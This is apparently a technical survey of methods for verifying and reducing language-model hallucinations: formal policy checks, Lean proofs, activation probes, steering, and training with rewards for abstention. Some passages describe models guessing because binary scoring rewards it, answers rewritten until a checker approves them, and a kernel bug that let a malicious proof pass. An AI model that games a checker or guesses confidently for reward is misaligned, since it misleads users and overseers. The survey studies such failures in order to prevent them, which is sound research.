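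Translation works best on clear sentences about things the rules already have words for. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English into a logic for statements about the order of events. It has several models propose formulas, then uses the differences in meaning between the formulas to steer the models towards one. It reached accuracies of 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered data sets. But filtering for ambiguity and inconsistency had removed 48% of the benchmark data, and company policies still contain their ambiguous sentences. With driving laws, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary.

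*Position* (2026) argues that a sound checker certifies every formal statement it accepts, whichever language model wrote the translation, whereas a model judging the answer directly can accept a false one. This is an advantage over using a model as the final judge only if translation errors are rarer than the judging errors they replace.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon has offered this method to all customers of its Bedrock service since August 2025. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS repeated the figure in June 2026. Research by An and colleagues shows what such a figure can mean.

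Their system has three language models translate each answer into formulas, then uses the solver to compare them. By default, it gives a verdict on a claim only if all three translations imply it. This catches many random errors, but not a misreading that all three models share.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 answers to questions about written policies, running each three times for 1,689 decisions. They define soundness as 1 minus the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions. The system made 10 wrong approvals, so its soundness was 99.4%, but a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The system approved correct answers in only 169 of 1,131 decisions, or 15%, and 89% of all decisions ended without an approval. Its accuracy, the share of decisions that correctly sorted an answer as valid or not valid, was 42%.

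| Checker | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 10.8% |

The last column matters most to someone reading an approved answer, and Amazon's lead there is small. Its 5.6% is based on only 179 approvals, so the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 10%, and the true uncertainty is larger because each answer appears three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when simply asked to judge the answers, approved almost four times as many correct ones, and a similar share of its approvals were wrong. The only other system above 99% soundness was *LINC*, an older design in which a language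 model translates the text into formal logic for a theorem prover to check. It made one wrong approval but failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Amazon's system, because nobody had reviewed the rules it used. An and colleagues also made many of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition, and they acknowledge that real chatbot errors may differ.

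The verdicts also help repair answers. In a test on human-reviewed policies from six businesses, a language model used the solver's counterexamples to rewrite rejected answers. After three rounds, the share of answers that the system itself approved had risen from 9% to 46%. Rewriting until a checker approves can teach a model to write bad answers that pass, but the logical check was much less prone to this than the other methods. On 14 questions that the source text couldn't answer, it approved one rewritten answer after up to ten rounds, while three of the other methods approved all 14.

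The product returns these verdicts but doesn't block anything, so the customer's software must handle unapproved answers. In the researchers' version, each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average.

### Writing and reviewing the rules

This kind of check uses only text, so it works with any proprietary model, and it needs no labelled answers to set a threshold. Its main drawback is that it takes time from people who know the policy. Amazon's software drafts the rules from a document. An and colleagues measured the effect of reviewing a draft for Ryanair's refund policy. The review took several hours, raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45%, and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The test had only 62 cases, some of which the reviewers had already used while revising the rules, so it doesn't show that wrong approvals became very rare.

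Much of the work was deciding what the policy meant. The policy offered a refund after a delay of at least five hours but left unclear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it, an ambiguity no solver can settle. The solver did expose a conflict between two drafted rules. One denied refunds to everyone who missed a flight that operated, and the other granted them to passengers who were denied boarding. A question about denied boarding came back as "Impossible", which led the reviewers to the missing exception.

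Amazon's system uses fixed templates to turn formal rules into "if … then …" sentences for reviewers who can't read formal logic, so no language model can introduce a new error at that step. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a similar idea in Astrogator, a tool for checking generated code. Its formal language is close enough to ordinary English for users to confirm what they asked for. Large policies still take a long time to review with either approach, since one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

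Even good rules catch only some errors. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver and a knowledge base audited by clinicians to check whether the diagnosis in an AI-written radiology report follows from the report's findings. This improved precision and lost only a modest number of correct diagnoses. But if the model describes a shadow on the lung that isn't in the image, a diagnosis based on it can still pass.

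### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics suits this method better than company policy does because its definitions are already exact. Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, checks every step of a proof with a small core program called the kernel. Its library, Mathlib, supplies definitions that human experts have reviewed. A model can submit a thousand failed proofs without making the kernel more likely to accept a false theorem, whereas each further attempt to pass a statistical filter is another chance for an error to get through.

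On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about machine-checked mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The error was in one manuscript that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

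Lean would have rejected the faulty step if the code had covered it. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to believe this than the withdrawals, which are weak evidence because they amount to a single error. Since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, that error would more likely than not have fallen among them by chance.

Readers still have to check what the code proves. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

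Xena also gives a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. The Lean statement is that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n\ge 3$. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem too weak would be more dangerous, since the proof would still succeed.

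Checking a theorem's formal statement can be hard even for experts. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions that matter.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean fixed one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement (Lean, 2026). *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) reports that an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, revealed the bug. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have it. Running two independent checkers is therefore a sensible precaution, though a proof could in principle exploit a different bug in each.

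Writing Lean code used to require specialists. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can now verify their own papers. Company policies have no equivalent of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematical definitions and proofs, so each business still has to agree on its own definitions.

### Running code, looking up identifiers and restricting output

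Exact checks that need no logic solver can catch many errors. If an answer depends on a calculation, the model can write a short program for the system to run. The arithmetic will then be right, though the model may have chosen the wrong formula. Tests can check generated software, and *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats them as a form of specification. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a leave calculator could pass tests at 12 and 36 months and still be wrong at 24.

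A formal proof can cover every input, but it again depends on correct translation. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) has AI agents translate both a program and its intended behaviour into a language built for proofs. It warns that the result isn't a complete verification of the original program, because nobody has formally proved all the translations correct. Tests help here too by exposing a specification that doesn't match the intended behaviour.

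For references, case numbers and product codes, a developer can look up each identifier in a database and reject any that don't exist. A model may also attach a real identifier to the wrong paper, so the lookup should compare the title and authors too. It should also check whether the entry is still valid. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

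A system can also prevent invalid identifiers by restricting the model to a list of permitted entries. At each step, the software assigns zero probability to every token that can't lead to an entry on the list and rescales the rest. With a proprietary model, this works only if the provider offers the feature. Otherwise, the developer can check the finished answer against the list and ask the model again if it doesn't match.

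The restriction guarantees that the entry exists, but not that it is the right answer. A model that may answer only with names from a list of medieval queens can still wrongly name Urraca of Castile as Afonso II's mother. If the list omits the correct answer, Dulce of Barcelona, the restriction forces a wrong answer unless the developer includes "none of these" as an option.

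## Reading and steering internal activations

When a model picks the wrong name from a list of permitted ones, its text may give no sign of the error. A developer who has the model's weights can also examine its internal computations. Language models process text in a stack of layers, typically 28 to 48 in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each layer produces 2,000 to 5,000 numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations often differ between true and false statements, so a developer can read them to detect errors or change them to prevent errors.

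### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect statements or answers and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on each and save the activations from one layer, often at the last token.
3. Fit a classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Apply the classifier to new text as the model generates it.

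The linear version computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement is false. If a layer had only two activations, $h=(2,-1)$, and the fit gave $w=(1.5,\,0.5)$ and $b=-1$, then $w\cdot h+b$ would be 1.5 and $p$ would be 0.82.

The signal that distinguishes true answers from false ones can be very simple. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) averaged the activations for true and false answers separately and took the direction from one average to the other. Scoring answers by their position along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.83. When they removed the direction from the activations, detection fell to chance. Logistic regression on all the activations reached 0.95, and none of 12 more elaborate designs did better.

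However, the answers in that test were supplied with the datasets. In a pilot on 817 examples, a probe scored 0.94 on supplied answers, but the direction found on those answers scored only 0.48 on text the model had written. A probe for a deployed system should therefore be trained on answers that a model generated.

### Probes for invented names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on long, detailed texts written by open-weight models. They used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label the names, dates and citations in these texts as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50.

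Their probe scores every token as the model writes it. A name or date gets the highest score among its tokens, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. A stronger version also trains adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Task | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
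| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data included neither the medical questions nor the mathematics, so the probes learned more than a list of invented names. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe still led on long answers but only tied with semantic entropy on trivia and mathematics.

Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long answers, however many examples they had. Adapters also change what the model writes, but Obeso and colleagues kept the change very small by penalising it in training, and the probe on Llama 3.1 8B still scored 0.89.

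These scores are too low for strict filtering. At a threshold that flags 10% of the supported names and dates in long factual answers, the best probe catches 72% of the invented ones. When the system stopped and abstained at the first high-scoring token, it lost about half of its right answers in order to reduce hallucinations meaningfully. The probes may also miss false links between real things. For example, the false claim "Afonso II was the son of Urraca of Castile" names two real people, so it contains no invented name to flag.

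### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe without truth labels to predict semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among repeated answers to a question. For each training question, they sample ten answers, compute the entropy and classify it as high or low. The probe learns to predict that class from the activations of a single answer, so it needs no repeated sampling after training. It works almost as well on activations from before the first token of the answer, which means a system could abstain without generating anything.

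To test whether the probe tracks uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia prompt. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on prompts with such passages.

On familiar tasks, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels. On new tasks with short answers, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher. They still did worse than sampling ten answers, and like sampling, they miss errors that a model repeats every time.

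### Attention-based detectors

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Attention consists of many units called heads, some of which mainly copy information from the prompt. When a model answers from a document, a detector can check whether these heads attend to the document. ReDeEP makes this check and also measures how strongly the layers that hold learned knowledge change the model's prediction. Low attention to the document and a large change from stored knowledge both raise its hallucination score.

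ReDeEP had some of the best published results on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that most of this performance came from the benchmark's mix of tasks. RAGTruth has three tasks, and Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data but in only about half of its other responses. Flagging every text written from structured data, and nothing else, gives an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP scored 0.73 overall, but 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64 within the three tasks.

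A simple probe recognised the structured-data task perfectly, so any detector that reads activations could rely on the same shortcut. A developer should therefore compute the AUROC within each type of request as well as across all of them.

### Transfer to new datasets

The main criticism of probes is that they fail on data unlike their training data. Dubanowska and colleagues found that every internal detector they tested performed close to chance on a new dataset. Lee and colleagues found that the directions separating true from false answers in different datasets were nearly perpendicular to each other.

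*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows that such failures don't prove the conjecture by Yona and colleagues that models may never fully separate their true answers from their errors. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of statement, such as definitions, logic or facts about fiction, worked on the other kinds. They almost entirely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on answers the model had changed to agree with the user. But one probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so the activations did contain the information that the narrower probes had missed. Many of these statements were as simple as "A triangle has three sides", however, so the result doesn't establish that a model's activations reveal whether its guess about an obscure king is right.

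Poor labels can also make a probe transfer badly, because right and wrong answers may differ in length or style. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) append the word "True" or "False" to each answer and train the probe to predict whether the word fits. They balance the examples so that neither the answer's style nor the added word alone predicts the label. Their probe beat one trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels in five of six tests on new datasets.

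Other new detectors change the probe's input. *TriLens* uses the entropy of next-token predictions extracted from each layer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* uses a small set of individual neurons. The table also includes the detector from *DRIFT*.

| Source | Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe | RAGTruth | Questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.51 |
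| Bhandari and colleagues | Trivia | General questions | 0.68–0.74 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Trivia | Questions on obscure subjects | 0.57–0.68 |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) | Trivia | Biomedical questions; Google queries | 0.87; 0.72 |
| *DRIFT* (2026) | One of four datasets | The other three | Mostly 0.72–0.88 |
| *TriLens* (2026) | One of four datasets | The other three | 0.85 on average |

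The newer results show that transfer is not always close to guessing, but some of the apparent progress probably comes from easier pairs of datasets. The same probe, SAPLMA from 2023, scored 0.55 in the test by Dubanowska and colleagues and averaged 0.68 in *TriLens*. The low scores on obscure subjects are also a concern, because models hallucinate most on those subjects. Training on several datasets at once helped in both *DRIFT* and the study by Ying and colleagues, so it is a sensible default.

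### Probing an open model that reads proprietary text

Customers of a proprietary model can still probe the activations of an open-weight model that reads the proprietary model's answers. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, call this second model an observer. It reads the source document, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. They average a middle layer's activations over the answer's tokens, compress the average to 512 numbers and fit a logistic regression on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth answers. The probe estimates whether the answer contains anything the document doesn't support.

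With Qwen2.5 14B as the observer, the results depended on which model wrote the answers:

| Writer | Answers with unsupported content | AUROC, probe | AUROC, probe plus span detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Four open-weight models | 38–56% | 0.84–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 |

Probes keep most of their accuracy on text from models that were not in their training data. Leaving one model's text out of training lowered the score by at most about 0.02. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe's AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text by other models than on text by its own model. A token-level detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) dropped from 0.84 to 0.81 on average for unseen models, and its lowest score was 0.78, on GPT-4's text.

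The loss may be larger with current flagship models, since the models that wrote the text in Rathmayr and colleagues' study all date from 2023. Obeso and colleagues also found that every probe did worse on text by larger models, perhaps because a small observer lacks some of the facts that a large model states correctly. Missing facts matter less when the prompt contains the source, because the observer then only has to compare two texts.

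Probing the observer worked much better than asking it. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 3B whether any part of an answer was unsupported, the probability of "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.88 for the probe on the same model. They tried only one simple prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

The probe's threshold must also suit the deployment. At the default of 50%, its F1 score was only 0.40 on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where errors were rare. On another benchmark, the probes kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

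### Inference-time intervention

If false statements lie in one direction among the activations, a developer can try pushing the model the other way. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023. They fit a probe to every attention head and select the heads whose probes best separate true from false. At each new token, they change the output $h$ of a selected head to

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

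Here $\theta$ is the unit vector from the average false statement to the average true one, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method leaves the weights unchanged and adds negligible computation.

The method raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, an early open-weight chat model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Stronger shifts made answers more truthful but less helpful. TruthfulQA scores are also weak evidence of accuracy on rare facts, and Yona and colleagues warn that tests built on common misconceptions can hide how often models get rare facts wrong.

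Later experiments showed smaller or mixed effects. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B along directions specific to one kind of truth, which raised its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general direction slightly worsened performance even though that direction detected falsehoods of every kind, so a direction that detects errors well does not necessarily help correct them.

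*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) instead dampens activation patterns that accompany hallucinations. With a filter learned from image descriptions, Gemma 3 4B chose the right answer on 30.1% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, up from 24.8%. An older filter, Nullu, lowered the score slightly, to 24.4%. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) adjusts each attention head's influence according to how well a probe on that head predicts whether an answer agrees with its source.

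### Contrasting layers with DoLa

DoLa, which Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues published in 2023, needs no labels or probes. It assumes that factual knowledge enters a model's predictions mostly in later layers. A developer can extract a next-token distribution from an earlier layer as well as the final one, and DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between the two:

$$\text{score}(x)=\log q_{\text{final}}(x)-\log q_{\text{early}}(x).$$

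At each step, DoLa picks the early layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. It keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, because otherwise a nonsense token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would score highest. The new probabilities are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$.

Suppose the early layer gives Urraca a probability of 0.5 and Dulce 0.1, and the final layer gives them 0.5 and 0.4. Ordinary decoding favours Urraca because it uses only the final layer. DoLa uses the ratios of final to early probability, which are 1 and 4, and normalises them to 20% for Urraca and 80% for Dulce. But if the model had learned the wrong mother, the later layers would raise Urraca's probability, and DoLa would reinforce the error.

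In the original tests, DoLa raised the TruthfulQA scores of the first LLaMA models by 12 to 17 percentage points. It also made the models more likely to repeat sentences, which Chuang and colleagues countered with a repetition penalty. When Lee and colleagues used DoLa's contrast as a detector on newer 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, its AUROC was only 0.58. Because that test scored supplied answers, it is weak evidence about how well DoLa corrects a model's own text, but the result gives little reason to expect the early gains on current models.

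### IntroConformal's guarantee for image descriptions

A score computed from activations can guarantee an error rate only after a designer calibrates a threshold on labelled examples. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) does this for models that describe images. It splits each description into claims and compares two scores. One measures how similar a claim's activations in the last four layers are to those in the preceding eight, on the theory that they become less similar when the model hallucinates. The other is a version of P(True), the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the same model judges the claim against the image.

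They calibrated each score on 400 labelled images and deleted claims below the threshold. The ranges cover nine combinations of model and task:

| | Similarity of activations | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.49–0.58 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Average share of false claims among those kept | 2.0–7.5% | 0.3–7.5% |
| Descriptions left empty | 43–94% | 0–78% |

Both scores met the same bound. The similarity score was barely better than guessing, so the filter had to empty more descriptions to meet that bound.

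The bound itself is looser than the 10% Atabuzzaman and colleagues aimed for. With 90% probability over the calibration set, the average share of false claims is at most 17%. The extra 7 points come from choosing among up to $m=20{,}000$ thresholds, which with $n=400$ images and a permitted failure chance of $\delta=0.1$ adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\approx 0.07.$$

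Choosing among only 20 thresholds would have added less than 3 points. The standard proof also requires the list to be fixed in advance, but IntroConformal takes its candidate thresholds from the calibration scores.

Rathmayr and colleagues' probe, which learned from thousands of labelled answers, beat asking the model by a wide margin. Similarity is a fixed formula, so its weak score doesn't mean that asking a model is generally better than reading its activations.

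### Labels, running costs and model versions

Probes take little compute because they use activations the model already computes. The probe by Rathmayr and colleagues takes less than half a millisecond, while a separate observer adds 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer, depending on its size.

Labelling the responses costs more. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled responses for their main probes, although 2,000 were enough for an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on three other models.

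A probe is also tied to one version of one model. When Rathmayr and colleagues loaded the observer at a different numerical precision, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. Further training can also move the relevant directions. Ying and colleagues trained probes on plain truths and tested whether they detected answers changed to please the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. After any update to the weights, a team has to test the probe again, probably refit it, and recalibrate any guarantee.

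A probe trained on one model may work on another without new labels. *HalluWord* (2026) describes a linear map, fitted on texts that both models have processed, that translates one model's activations into the other's. Across all 30 pairings of six vision-language models, the reused probes had an average F1 score of 0.85.

When a provider updates a proprietary model, the observer's weights don't change, so the probe still runs, but the team has to recheck the probe's threshold.

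## Training models to be accurate or to abstain

Training changes a model's weights, so no separate detector has to run alongside the model afterwards. It can reduce hallucination by teaching the model more facts or by teaching it to output "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. Whether the model learns to abstain depends heavily on how developers score its answers.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

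Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses an unknown birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than it would earn by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, however unlikely a guess is to be right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

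The same incentive to guess applies when developers use right-or-wrong scores as a training reward. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about generating and judging statements explains why models make errors after initial training. The incentive to guess helps explain why later training leaves many of those errors in place.

### The confidence-target rule

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target $t$ and stating it in the question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

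$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains $0.8-0.2\times 3=0.2$ points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses $0.4\times 3-0.6=0.6$ points. (The text of the proposal gives this penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.) The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9.

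The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues published results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The last three columns show what each model would score per 100 questions under different rules:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right answers only | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
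| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini scores higher than the newer model when only right answers count, although it makes almost three times as many errors. With either target, the newer model scores much higher than o4-mini but still lower than a model that always abstains.

If a model knew its true chance of being right and answered only when that chance exceeded $t$, then on average at least a fraction $t$ of its answers would be right. He, He and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and stress that it describes ideal behaviour.

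### Supervised examples of refusal

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to train it on examples. In R-Tuning, a developer finds training questions that the model can't answer, replaces their correct answers with "I don't know", and trains the model on these new labels. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a data set by sampling 256 answers to each question and relabelling the question if all of them were wrong.

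The labels suit only one model, because other models know different facts. They are also crude, because a question keeps its ordinary label even if only one of the 256 answers is right. The model therefore learns to answer a question it nearly always gets wrong.

### Preference training on factuality rankings

Many developers train models on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than one that admits ignorance.

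Developers can avoid this by ranking answers by factuality. They sample several answers to a prompt, split each into claims, check the claims, and prefer the answer with the larger share of correct ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains on each pair without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to prompt $x$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

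Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far $\pi$ moves from $\pi_0$. The loss falls as the ratio of the answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_0$ grows for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Katherine Tian and colleagues tested this method on Llama 2 7B in 2023. Compared with Meta's chat version of the model, it cut the factual error rate by 58% in biographies and by 40% in medical answers. Any mistakes the checker makes carry over into the rankings. A model can also improve its share of correct claims by leaving out doubtful ones.

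### Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

A developer can also build abstention into the reward. TruthRL, a method from Wei and colleagues, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the confidence-target rule, the best policy under this reward answers whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

They trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. If both earn −1, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention earns 0 instead, it becomes more likely. In a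 group that also contains right answers, the abstention's reward can fall below the average, which makes abstaining less likely.

Wei and colleagues compared these methods on four sets of factual questions. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents. RLKF is a form of preference training that ranks refusals above wrong answers when the model doesn't know the answer.

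| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Supervised, correct answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 74% |
| RLKF | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 58% |
| Reinforcement, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

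R-Tuning made far fewer errors than the untrained model, but it withheld right and wrong answers at about the same rate. It answered 19.9% of all questions correctly, while randomly withholding the untrained model's answers at the same answer rate would have left 20.1% correct. TruthRL answered 31.0% correctly, compared with 19.4% for random withholding at its answer rate, so it had learned to abstain mainly where it would have been wrong.

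TruthRL still fell short of the best possible policy. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, only 34% of the answers it gave were right. A policy that answered only when it had a better than 50% chance of being right would, on average, get more than half of its answers right.

### Setting the size of the reward

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that changing the reward for abstention controls the trade-off between right answers and errors. Moderate rewards substantially reduced errors with little loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

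A fixed reward can also make training fail. *KARL* (2026) describes models that abstained too much early in training and never recovered. At that stage, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always earns the higher reward. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the abstention reward during training, using the group of responses to each question to gauge the model's confidence. The method preserved accuracy but beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, so the evidence for this adjustment is modest.

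### Training one model for many confidence targets

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk, and applications may need different targets, such as 0.9 for a medical service and 0.3 for a quiz app. An earlier attempt to train one model for many targets varied the target in the prompt and the penalty in the reward, but the model behaved almost the same at every target.

He and colleagues trace this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If six of eight responses are wrong and two abstain, each wrong answer earns −1 with a target of 0.5 and −9 with a target of 0.9. After the division, an abstention's advantage is 1.73 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It affects the advantages only in groups that also contain right answers, which were rare.

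The RLEC method subtracts the average but doesn't divide. Without the division, large penalties would dominate training, so RLEC multiplies every reward at target $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raises $b$ from 0 to 1. Because this factor is positive, it doesn't affect whether answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

On eight benchmarks, raising the accuracy target from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the target. A 30-billion-parameter version did better overall, with accuracy falling short of the target by an average of 0.1 percentage points across all questions and ten targets.

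Despite that average, RLEC failed badly on rare facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger model fell short by 37 points on average, as did a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. RLEC abstained more often there, but its remaining answers were hardly more accurate. It worked much better on competition mathematics, where a model can often detect whether a solution is going well.

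### Rewards built on proper scoring rules

A model can learn to state a calibrated confidence instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. A scoring rule grades a stated confidence once the outcome is known, and it is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. One proper scoring rule is the Brier score, $(q-c)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

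Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from an ordinary reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward $c-(q-c)^2$. For an answer with chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

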